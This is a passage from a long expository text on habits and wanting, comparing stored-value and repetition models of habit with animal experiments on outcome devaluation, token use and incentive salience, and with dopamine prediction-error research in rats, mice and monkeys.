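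In the example with the lever and the chain, long training leaves the lever with a habit strength of about 1 and the chain with about 0. If habit alone governed the agent, it would press the worthless lever forever, because each press is exactly what the habit system expected and the error is 0. In the model, however, the agent combines value and habit. A simple version gives each action the score

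(1 − w)Q + wH

where Q is the action's current value according to the goal-directed system and w is the weight of habit. Once the pellets are worthless, the lever scores w and the chain 0.4(1 − w). With w at 0.2, the chain wins by 0.32 to 0.2 and the agent switches immediately. With w at 0.5, the lever wins by 0.5 to 0.2 and the agent carries on.

The amount of training also matters. With w still at 0.5, the agent keeps pressing the lever only if the lever's habit strength is above 0.4. After two presses the habit strength is 0.36, so the agent switches. After three it is 0.488, so the agent keeps pressing. (Rats need far more training, so a realistic learning rate would be much lower.) The table shows how the agent trained with three presses behaves during the test, alongside the model-free agent from before.

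| Presses since the pellets lost their worth | Stored value of the lever | Habit strength of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.328, so the agent switches | 0.832 |

The habit weakens only when the agent takes other actions. Suppose the agent whose lever habit has a strength of 1 happens to pull the chain twice in a row. The lever's habit strength falls to 0.64 and the chain's rises to 0.36. The chain now scores 0.38 to the lever's 0.32, so the agent keeps pulling it.

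Miller and colleagues simulated a similar change over a longer period. One action produced a reward on half of all trials and the other never did, and after 1,000 trials their reward rates were swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that the second action was now better, but the habit system began to favour it only long afterwards, once the agent was choosing it more consistently. The weights varied in this simulation, with habit gaining influence as it strengthened and losing some after the change.

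Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, makes the weights depend on certainty, as Daw and colleagues do, but keeps the value-free rule for habits. His habit system tracks how far the agent's actions depart from the habitual ones, and it becomes more certain as the agent becomes more predictable. For an action that varies in strength, such as how fast to press, the agent uses a weighted average of the habitual and goal-directed strengths. For example, if the habitual strength is 2 and the goal-directed strength is 0 because there is nothing to gain, the agent presses with a strength of 0.5 when the habit system is three times as uncertain as the goal-directed one, and 1.5 when it is a third as uncertain.

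Bogacz trained his simulated agent for either 120 or 360 trials and then set the expected reward to 0. At first, the agent with more training pressed harder, even though it expected no reward. In another simulation, Bogacz reversed the correct responses to two stimuli. The old habit kept strengthening for about 20 trials because the agent was still making the old response. In this model, a separate valuation system supplies the reward's current value, but Bogacz does not specify how the system computes it. The model therefore explains why a habit is insensitive to devaluation, but it assumes and does not explain the rest of the agent's sensitivity to it.

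### Where the accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that a well-trained agent will keep working for a worthless reward, so outcome devaluation can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for actions that an agent has repeated many times for little reward. Suppose an agent has pressed a lever 100 times for a reward of 0.1 because nothing else in the room gave a reward. A button beside the lever then starts giving 0.3, and the agent learns this. An agent that goes by stored values compares 0.1 with 0.3 and switches to the button. On the repetition account, even with a learning rate of 0.02, the lever has reached a habit strength of 0.87. If habit and value have equal weight, the lever scores 0.48 and the button 0.15, so the agent keeps pressing the lever despite its smaller reward.

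The experiment needs the better-paid button to distinguish the two accounts. A finding that the most repeated actions were the least sensitive to devaluation would fit both, since repetition also makes the stored values more certain and so gives them control.

The two accounts also make different predictions about habits that stop being rewarded. Suppose the woman who checks her phone in every lift goes on holiday and finds only messages from her office. If a stored value drives her checking, each disappointment lowers that value, and the habit should fade without any effort from her. If the habit is a link between lifts and reaching for her phone, each check strengthens the link even when it disappoints her, and she will lose the habit only by doing something else in lifts. *Habits without values* also explains why people and animals in repeated-choice experiments commonly tend to repeat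 their last choice whatever its outcome, whereas a stored value gives no reason to repeat a choice that has just failed.

There is also evidence for stored values. Unlike a bare link between a situation and a movement, a stored value can act as a secondary reinforcer, so an agent might learn something new in order to reach a lever whose food has become worthless. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals learned a new response to a signal even though the food it had once announced had lost its worth, which suggests that the signal had a stored value. This is evidence that animals store values, but not that their habits consist of them. The difference between the two accounts also matters for the claim that reward creates new desires. If habits contain no value, a habit can grow to any strength without making its result more attractive to the agent.

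### Why "model-free" does not mean "habitual"

In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) still pair "model-free" with "habitual" when they describe how the brain controls action. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the main reason for the pairing, which is that in both cases people respond based on past rewards rather than current goals.

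But "model-free" describes how an agent arrives at a choice, while "habitual" describes whether the choice changes when the value of its outcome does. An agent can be model-free without having habits in this sense. A homeostatic agent that has learned separate values for pressing when hungry and when full will stop as soon as it is full, without any model of what pressing leads to. A model-free agent with a learning rate of 1 values each action by the last reward it produced, so it acts on a stored value after a single trial, which few people would call a habit. An agent can also have habits without stored values if it repeats its past actions under the rule in *Habits without values*.

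*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues against pairing habits with model-free learning, because model-free learning depends entirely on the value of outcomes, whereas habits are independent of outcomes. Its example is a dog that has learned to obey for treats. The objection is only partly right, since the dog may keep obeying for a while after the treats stop. The value it has stored for obeying depends on past rewards rather than current ones. Whether this counts as a habit depends on whether a habit must be independent of current reward or of reward altogether.

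Heinz, Icoez and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanisms in Alcohol Use Disorders*, raise a more practical problem. In the laboratory tasks that separate model-based from model-free behaviour, both earn rewards, so a person may choose either, whereas a habit is supposed to be automatic. A person who scores as model-free in such a task may have made every choice deliberately.

Miller and colleagues class both model-free and model-based control as goal-directed, because both use expected reward, and treat habit as a separate, value-free process. Bogacz's model follows this division. Its goal-directed system stores an expected reward for each action and updates it using the reward prediction error, so the quantity that Daw and colleagues identify with habit becomes part of goal-directed control. However, this division also counts an agent as goal-directed when expected reward leads it to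 press five times for pellets it no longer wants, though such an agent is hardly acting on its goals.

The choice of definition therefore determines which artificial agents have habits.

| Agent | Stored-value account | Repetition account |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state | Has habits from the start | Has none |
| Planner that recalculates every value before acting | Has none | Has none |
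| Planner that looks a few steps ahead and uses stored values beyond that | Partly habitual | Has none |
| REINFORCE, which adjusts its policy directly | Stores no values, but can persist in the same way | Has none, because reward scales every change |
| Agent that learns to repeat its own past actions | Has none | Has habits |

REINFORCE fits neither account well. If training has brought an agent's probability of pressing a lever to 95 per cent and the pellets then become worthless, each press earns a reward of 0 and leaves the probability at 95 per cent. The same unrewarded presses would lower a stored value and strengthen a habit made of repetition. Under REINFORCE, the response declines only when the agent does something else and earns a reward for it.

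Few artificial agents are designed to form habits by observing their own behaviour, but *Active inference and learning* (Friston and colleagues, 2016) describes one that does. It searches a T-shaped maze in which the reward may be in either arm and a cue at the bottom shows which. Visiting the cue first makes sense while the agent is unsure where the reward is. In one simulation, the reward stayed in the same arm for 64 trials, but the agent still formed a habit of visiting the cue first, which then prevented it from going straight to the reward.

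Neural networks are harder to classify by their training algorithm. A model-free algorithm may train a network whose inputs include the lever, the chain, and a signal for which food is worth having that day. If the signal varied during training, the network could learn to use it and would then switch from the lever to the chain on the first trial after the signal changed. The same network trained without the signal could not make that immediate switch.

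## Behavioural experiments on animals

Experimenters infer an animal's motives from what it does after they change its circumstances. Learning a new action to reach or escape something is better evidence of a motive than repeating an old action, which may only be a habit. Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s looked for acquired drives by testing whether animals would learn new actions.

### Learned fear

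In 1948 the American psychologist Neal Miller placed rats in the white half of a two-part box, gave them electric shocks and let them escape into the black half. He then stopped the shocks, and the rats kept running. The running could have been a habit, so Miller closed the door between the halves and made it open when a rat turned a small wheel. Many of the rats learned to turn it. When he disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door instead, they stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

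Both actions let the rat leave the white compartment, though neither had ever ended a shock. Miller concluded that fear of the compartment had become a drive, and that relief from this fear strengthened whatever the rat had just done.

However, some of the rats' dislike of the white side may have been innate. *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape* compared rats that had learned to flee from white to black with rats that had learned to flee from black to white. Once the shocks stopped, the rats fleeing white ran faster and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. Other experimenters found in 1955 that rats would often press a bar or turn a wheel to get from the black side to the white, so some of the pressing and turning may have been exploration. Some later researchers could not get most of their animals to learn a new response.

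A learner that corrects its errors should lose its fear of the white compartment as it repeatedly finds the compartment harmless. Escape could slow this down, because an animal that always leaves early never learns that staying is safe. But a history of escaping doesn't seem to make fear last longer by itself. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, some rats could avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform, while their partners received the same signals and shocks but could not control them. When the experimenters removed the platform and stopped the shocks, the two groups did not differ in how they learned that the signal was now harmless.

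The avoiding action can last much longer. *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories, describes dogs that Richard Solomon and colleagues trained to jump a barrier when a buzzer signalled a coming shock. The experimenters then turned the shock device off for good and kept sounding the buzzer. This normally reduces fear, but the dogs went on jumping for a long time. If they were no longer afraid, the jumping was probably a habit, but the jumping alone can't show whether they were still afraid. Because the dogs were repeating an old action, they are weaker evidence of a lasting motive than Miller's rats.

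### Working for tokens

John Wolfe's experiments at Yale, published in 1936, tested whether experience can make an animal work for something it previously had no use for. He taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave one grape per chip. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, the chimpanzees at first grabbed white chips and brass slugs with equal eagerness. The slugs fitted the machine but bought nothing. Within a few days, three females who shared a cage were stealing white chips from one another and leaving the slugs on the floor. The chimpanzees lifted a heavy handle as readily for chips as for grapes, but would not lift it for slugs.

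The chimpanzees differed in how long they would wait for fruit. Velt stopped working if he had to hold his chips for an hour, whereas Moos and Bimba worked for chips that they couldn't exchange until the next day. Moos once collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle. When he started with no chips, he nearly always lifted the handle at least 100 times, but when Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it only 13 times. An agent with a single stored value for a chip would have worked equally hard in both cases. For Moos, each additional chip was worth less as his pile grew, even though he had not yet eaten the grapes he could exchange them for.

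The chimpanzees' choice of chip also depended on what each colour could be exchanged for. Thirsty chimpanzees ignored the chips that could be exchanged for grapes and took red ones, which could be exchanged for water. A yellow chip earned a ride home on the experimenter's shoulders. When he put a white rat on the floor beside a female called Bula, she edged round it, seized a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on his back. This is good evidence that she chose the chip for its result, and it suggests that she wanted it as a means to that result.

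Wolfe's delays show that a token can keep its appeal for a day while the animal still expects to exchange it, but not how long the appeal would last if the machine stopped giving rewards. Temporal-difference learning predicts that it would fade. A few animals seem to trade for no return. In another psychologist's study, a capuchin monkey called Trader sometimes handed over chips that got him nothing, or only bread, which he wouldn't eat. He usually did this after eating plenty of his favourite food. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that birds sometimes pushed objects other than tokens through the wire, although nobody had ever rewarded them for these. Some researchers think that ravens and capuchins that do this have come to enjoy exchange for its own sake. Habit is an equally good explanation, because training had rewarded the animals for handing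 things over.

Even while tokens still buy food, animals sometimes prefer the ones that buy less. *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations* (Beran and Parrish, 2021) describes an experiment in which ten capuchins chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Four monkeys chose whichever option bought more food. Another four preferred the three-piece token even to four or five one-piece tokens, and the last two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it bought less.

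### Testing whether a rat works for the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the experiment that established outcome devaluation as a test of habit in 1981. Their design had four steps:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind free, whatever they did.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters followed one of the foods with an injection that made the rats ill, until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food.
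3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it now delivered nothing. The experimenters counted the presses.
4. Pressing delivered food again, which showed whether the rats' aversion to it also held in the training box.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less in the third step. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so general upset can't explain the difference. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately: that pressing produced a certain food and that this food was now bad. On Thorndike's theory, both groups should have pressed equally.

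Pressing the lever delivers no food in the third step, so the rats can't learn from the spoiled food during the test. But without food, all the rats gradually stop pressing, so the experimenter has only a short time to detect a difference between the groups.

In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats which had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as if the food were still good. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of later studies replicated this result. The result became the main evidence that repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits.

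Sensitivity to devaluation also depended on the schedule of reward. A ratio schedule delivers food after a certain number of presses, while an interval schedule delivers it for the first press after a certain time has passed. Suppose a rat doubles its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute. If every tenth press delivers a pellet, the rat gets four pellets a minute instead of two. If a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds, it gets about two a minute at either rate. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats trained on a ratio schedule stayed sensitive to devaluation, while rats trained on an interval schedule became insensitive after earning the same number of rewards. Dickinson's explanation was that a rat on an interval schedule has little experience of getting more food by pressing more.

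### When long training does not produce a habit

Other experiments have not found that habits grow steadily with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol, which came after every third press on average. Before each test, the experimenters let them drink either alcohol, to reduce its appeal, or sugar water. On average, the rats pressed much less after drinking alcohol, and this effect was similar after 50 sessions and after 100 or more. Between these two points in training, however, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

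One reply is that this was a ratio schedule, which protects against habit. But that can't explain the result in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, which used an interval schedule and found the usual order reversed. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions of training, but not after two or eight. If insensitivity to devaluation indicates a habit, these rats had one almost from the start and later lost it.

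Other replies point to features of the training that matter more than its length. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box at the start of every trial, which gave the rats a clear signal to press. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session and insensitive after a few more. We would expect this if a habit is a link between a situation and an action, since a sharply defined situation should be easier to link. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with a single action became insensitive to devaluation after extended training on an interval schedule, but rats that could choose between two actions for different foods did not.

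Experimenters can now produce insensitivity quickly in mice too. Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) describes a team that first trained mice to act on their goals, then gave them four days of a different training that encouraged habits. Some of the mice that formed the habit kept responding at their old rate, while others slowed down considerably. How firmly an action has become a habit is therefore separate from how often the animal performs it.

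These replies defend the idea that training can create habits, but they weaken the claim that repetition alone is enough. The law of exercise and the value-free model of habit both treat repetition as the cause, so they need a further explanation for why a choice of actions or a ratio schedule should prevent a habit. Daw and colleagues' account better explains the effect of having a choice of actions, because it predicts that stored values stay uncertain when an agent divides its experience between two actions.

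The test also gives stronger evidence when pressing drops than when it doesn't. A drop is positive evidence that the rat expected a particular food. When there is no drop, the experimenter has only failed to find a difference, which can happen because there were too few rats or the test was too short. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. After long training, a rat may still press to get something but no longer picture it in detail, so that it expects "tasty food" and not the particular pellet that made it ill. Such a rat would keep pressing and would appear to be doing so from habit. Teaching it that *all* food in that box was bad should stop it, but would not stop a rat that was pressing from habit.

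### A cue that becomes attractive overnight

Devaluation experiments usually make a good outcome bad, but *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment that did the opposite. The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes for squirting liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

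After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never been in. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats had found the salt solution disgusting every time they tasted it, but they now went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

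A stored value can't predict this, because fifty bad experiences would have given the lever a strongly negative value, and nothing had happened to change that value by the first trial of the test.

A later test supports the same conclusion. After the first trials, the experimenters paired the lever with salt again, and the rats showed signs of enjoying the salt, so their most recent memories of the pairing were good. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

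Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes. They based it partly on older experiments in which salt-deprived rats chose to drink a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters had once mixed with salt. Incentive salience, or "wanting", is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, as distinct from the pleasure the reward gives. In the model, the animal works out this pull afresh each time it meets the cue:

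pull of the cue = r̃ + γV(s′), where r̃ is either κr or r + log κ

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of the state that follows. The factor κ represents the body's current state. It is 1 if that state is the same as in training, more than 1 if the animal's need is greater, and less than 1 if the animal is sated.

Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a need only strengthens or weakens a pull. Multiplication doesn't work for the salt lever. If r is −1.3 and nothing follows, a κ of 5 gives −6.5, so a salt-deprived rat should flee faster. Adding 1.61 instead gives 0.31, and the rat approaches. A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference within a group. Three salt solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, making the most disgusting one the best. Adding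 2.5 to each gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps them in order.

The formula describes the change but doesn't explain how an animal produces it. Each appetite has its own κ, since otherwise the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. The animal must therefore know that this lever signals salt, and a single stored number doesn't contain that information. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge this gap in the model, which Berridge helped to write. They conclude that the lever must evoke the salty taste itself, which the brain then evaluates according to the body's current needs. This is model-based in a minimal sense, because the animal predicts the outcome as well as its value. It need not involve elaborate planning, since even rats without a neocortex can revalue what they have learned about salt in this way.

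An ordinary model-based agent would still stay away from the lever. It would predict salt correctly but judge it by how good it had been in the past. It also needs a rule for working out what salt would be worth in a condition it has never experienced. Homeostatic reinforcement learning has such a rule, based on the body's set point for sodium. A solution that takes a well-supplied rat past this set point brings a deprived rat closer to it. An agent that combined this rule with a prediction of salt would approach the lever at once, but a homeostatic agent with only stored values would not, because it would have no value for the lever in that condition.

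The homeostatic explanation assumes that a rat knows, before it has ever been short of salt, that a salty taste will correct the deficiency. Evolution could well have built in this knowledge. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt may be the only food that changes from punishment to reward with the state of the body. The experiment shows that an animal can want a reward more than everything it has learned about that reward would predict, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a cue for money or praise, for which the body has no set point.

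### Having to taste it first

When rats have to act to get a reward, they are often slower to take account of a new need. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson studied this in the early 1990s. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for food. He then made them hungry and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered food. They pressed more only if he had earlier let them eat that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the food while full. Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning. On their account, an animal learns what a reward is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

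An older maze experiment by Donald Thistlethwaite fits this account. Rats that had always been thirsty in the maze learned where the water was. When they were hungry instead of thirsty, they still went to the water instead of the food. After they had eaten the food while hungry, they went to it whenever they were hungry.

The salt-deprived rats needed no such experience to approach the lever. Robinson and Berridge contrast this result with reports that rats newly deficient in salt fail to perform actions that would earn them salt. They conclude that a cue can become attractive before the animal knows that the outcome has become good. If so, a rat has at least two ways of wanting, which can conflict. It might be drawn to a salt cue but make no effort to get salt through an action it has learned.

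Daw and colleagues propose that eating in the new state makes the model-based system certain enough to take control, which doesn't require two kinds of wanting. Dayan and Berridge add that predictions from cues may be more certain than predictions from actions, because the animal doesn't have to estimate whether its action will work. On this view, the lever and the maze differ only in degree.

The behavioural evidence doesn't settle the question, partly because cues and actions are hard to separate. In other experiments, salt deficiency immediately increased rats' pressing of a lever that had previously delivered salt. The rats may have pressed it to get salt. But the lever had also signalled salt, so they may have been attracted to the lever itself, as rats were in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, and pressed it by grasping and gnawing it.

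### Approaching the signal

Attraction to a cue is easiest to see when approaching the cue has no effect on the reward. If a lever slides into a rat's cage a few seconds before food drops into a dish, some rats go to the dish and wait. Others run to the lever and sniff and gnaw it until the food arrives, although the food would come anyway. Psychologists call the first group goal-trackers and the second sign-trackers. How an animal approaches a cue depends on both the cue and the reward. Pigeons peck a lit key differently depending on whether it signals food or water. When the cue for food is another rat, a hungry rat greets and grooms it rather than biting it.

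David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking a key whose light signalled food, even though each peck cancelled the food. An agent that chose actions by their consequences would have learned to leave the key alone. The pigeons come close to wanting the signal more than the reward, but the light still predicted food, which arrived whenever a bird didn't peck. The experiment doesn't show that the key would have stayed attractive if the light had stopped predicting food.

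Sign-trackers also respond less consistently to devaluation. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that after short training, goal-trackers approached less when they were full, but sign-trackers did not. After long training, sign-trackers also approached less when full, so more training had made them more flexible. Yet when the experimenters paired the food with illness, sign-trackers with long training kept approaching the lever. Dayan and Berridge had suggested that a bodily state may change a cue's appeal more directly than a learned aversion does. That would explain the results after long training, but not why fullness had no effect after short training. In the salt experiment, both types of rat approached the lever equally.

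Approach is only one of three signs by which researchers recognise incentive salience. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists the other two: an animal will work to obtain the cue alone, and the cue makes it work harder for the reward. Working for the cue alone is especially useful evidence, because an animal that learns a new action to produce a cue can't be repeating an old habit. Even so, the animal may want the cue only because it predicts food. Neither Wolfe's experiments with chimpanzees nor the Williamses' with pigeons included the harder test of whether the animals would still learn new ways to reach the cue long after the food had stopped.

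Behaviour gives less direct evidence about pleasure. Rats lick their lips and paws at sweet tastes and gape at disgusting ones, and researchers treat these reactions as signs of "liking" and disgust. In the salt experiment, more than 80 per cent of the deprived rats made the "liking" movements at the lever before any salt arrived. They usually reached the lever within seconds of its appearance, but made the movements mostly towards the end of the lever's presentation. The movements show that the rats reacted to the lever somewhat as they would to a pleasant taste, but not whether an expected pleasure drew them to it or the attraction came first.

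## Recordings and manipulations of dopamine

An animal that approaches a lever is evidently attracted to it, but its behaviour doesn't reveal which signal taught it this attraction or whether pleasure plays any part. Neuroscientists have studied both questions through dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Most dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. The best-studied target of these fibres is the nucleus accumbens, in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum.

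### A burst that moves from the juice to the light

The physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkeys reached for the lever as soon as they saw the light, and the neurons fired when the light came on instead of when the juice arrived. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come.

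*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the reward prediction error in temporal-difference (TD) learning goes through the same changes. The drop in firing is the most informative change. It came more than a second after the light, when nothing happened in the room, so the neurons must have received information about when the juice was due.

Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons showed these responses. They responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, as we would expect if they carry a single number for how good things are. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause the burst, but new sights and sounds did for the first few presentations, even though they had never predicted a reward. The TD model also relies on the brain representing each moment after the light separately, and Schultz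 and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how it might do so.

Researchers are still working out how dopamine neurons calculate an error. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes mouse data from 2025 suggesting that they do it with input from just one type of neuron in the striatum.

### Creating an error artificially

Experimenters had to produce the dopamine burst themselves to test whether it causes learning, because recordings alone can't show this. Blocking gave them a good test. In blocking, an animal fails to learn about a cue added to one that already predicts the outcome, like the light added to the rabbits' familiar tone. If dopamine signals the prediction error, an artificial burst when the expected food arrives should make the animal learn about the added cue.

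Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, ran this test with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on through an optical fibre. Rats that received the artificial burst together with the expected reward did learn about the added cue, and the cue made them seek the reward more for a long time afterwards. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, other experimenters have imitated negative errors by briefly silencing the same neurons. Stimulation also works in monkeys. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two pictures, both followed by juice, with stimulation added to the juice for only one of them. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came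 to prefer the picture paired with stimulation.

What the rats learned from the burst is less clear. The added cue may have gained a stored value, as in TD learning, or the rats may have learned that it goes with this particular reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments designed to separate these possibilities. Stimulating rats' dopamine neurons linked the cues to whatever came next, including events that had no value, but gave the cues no value of their own. If this holds generally, a burst makes an animal learn which events follow which, and the animal works out a cue's value from those links.

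### A second error signal, for actions

Dopamine neurons that send their fibres to different places carry different signals. Greenstreet and colleagues compared the ventral striatum with the tail of the striatum, a region at the back that receives input from the brain's hearing areas. They asked whether dopamine in the tail carries an action prediction error, the signal that the repetition account of habit requires.

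In their task, a thirsty mouse pokes its nose into a central port and hears half a second of overlapping tones. Water is available at a port on one side if most of the tones are low, and at a port on the other side if most are high. A correct choice earns two microlitres of water.

The mice needed the tail of the striatum to learn this well. Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed it in 11 mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly and reached a lower best score than 10 controls. Destroying only the dopamine fibres that run to the tail had a similar effect in nine mice, compared with five controls. These differences are large, with group averages about two standard deviations apart. The mice without the dopamine fibres moved between the ports as quickly as the others, so slow movement doesn't explain their poor scores.

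The researchers then used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the ventral striatum of seven mice and in the tail of the striatum of ten. The table shows how the measurements differed between the two regions.

| Event | Dopamine in the ventral striatum | Dopamine in the tail of the striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Water arrives, or fails to | Rises, or dips | Hardly changes |
| Mouse turns away from the recorded side of the brain | Small response | Largest response |
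| Mouse learns the task | Response to the sound grows | Response to the movement shrinks |
| Mouse repeats its last action for the same sound | Response to the sound is larger | Response to the movement is smaller |
| Unfamiliar noise replaces the sound | Response to the sound is smaller | Response to the movement is larger |
| Water is more or less than usual | Changes with the amount | No significant change |

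The ventral signal behaves like a reward prediction error. The tail signal accompanies movement, and also appeared when mice turned while exploring an open box, but it changed with training in ways that a pure movement signal should not. In nine mice it fell by about 1.2 standard deviations between the first and last training sessions, and changes in speed or turning angle did not account for the fall. When white noise replaced the familiar sound in six trained mice, the signal rose again, even though the noise called for a turn they had already practiced. An action prediction error should rise in this case, because the mice had no established response to the noise.

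To test whether the signal drives learning, the experimenters used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, on trials where the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side opposite the stimulation. The shift was about 1.5 standard deviations in ten mice with weaker light and 2.1 in seven mice with stronger light. Stimulation had no effect on the choice in the same trial, so it did not directly make the mice turn. Similar stimulation in the ventral striatum did not produce this bias.

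When the mice chose freely between ports with no sound to guide them, the result was the opposite. They came to favour a port that gave them dopamine in the ventral striatum, but were indifferent to dopamine in the tail and neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. The tail signal can therefore strengthen an action without making anything more attractive to the mouse, which is good evidence that a habit can form separately from a desire.

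Greenstreet and colleagues built a computer model to show why an animal would need both reward and action prediction errors. One part of the model, an actor and a critic, learns from reward prediction errors. The other part learns from action prediction errors and only repeats what the model has been doing, so by itself its choices stay random. The reward-driven part can learn by itself, but the two parts learn faster together. Once the reward-driven part begins to choose correctly, the repeating part reinforces those choices. If the actor's connections also fade when few reward prediction errors remain, the repeating part gradually takes over.

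The mice showed a similar handover. Briefly silencing neurons in the tail hardly changed the mice's choices early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice were choosing correctly on more than 65 per cent of trials.

The study supports the repetition account more directly than any behavioural experiment so far. But it changed only the amount of water and never made water unattractive, so it doesn't establish by the test of outcome devaluation that the trained choices were habits. Greenstreet and colleagues also excluded eight mice because recordings aimed at the tail showed responses to reward. Microscopy confirmed that the probe had missed the tail in six of them. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the lack of reward responses in the remaining mice slightly weaker evidence. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet and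 colleagues saw this in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

### Errors about things that have no value

Dopamine in the ventral striatum also responds to surprises unrelated to reward, even though the case for a pure reward prediction error is strongest there. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in 14 rats as they experienced pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. No food followed, and the rats didn't have to do anything.

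Dopamine rose at every cue at first, then declined as the cues became familiar. It declined faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not. In another group of five rats, the experimenters reversed the order after training, and the response to B and D returned at once. Novelty can't explain this, because the rats had heard these cues many times. Another six rats heard the familiar cues in new pairs, A before D and C before B, and the response also returned.

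The rats had learned from the pairs. After separately learning that B meant food, control rats went to the food port more for A than for C, although food had never followed A. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also reflected this inferred value. When the experimenters inactivated part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, the rats no longer made the inference but still responded to B.

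Kutlu (2022) found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice rose at new, neutral cues and faded as the mice got used to them. Artificially raising or lowering dopamine during that period changed how well the mice later learned about the cues.

Dopamine levels can also reflect a value that has just changed. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar water and then choose between the two. Dopamine release for the reward they had just consumed fell quickly and returned to normal when they were hungry again. Stored values alone would explain this only if the rats had already learned a separate value for each bodily state.

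These findings still fit the idea that dopamine signals a prediction error, but they show that the error is not only about reward. An animal that learns which neutral events go together is building a model of its surroundings, so dopamine may contribute to goal-directed action as well as to the model-free learning that researchers first linked it to.

### Predicting rewards or tracing their causes

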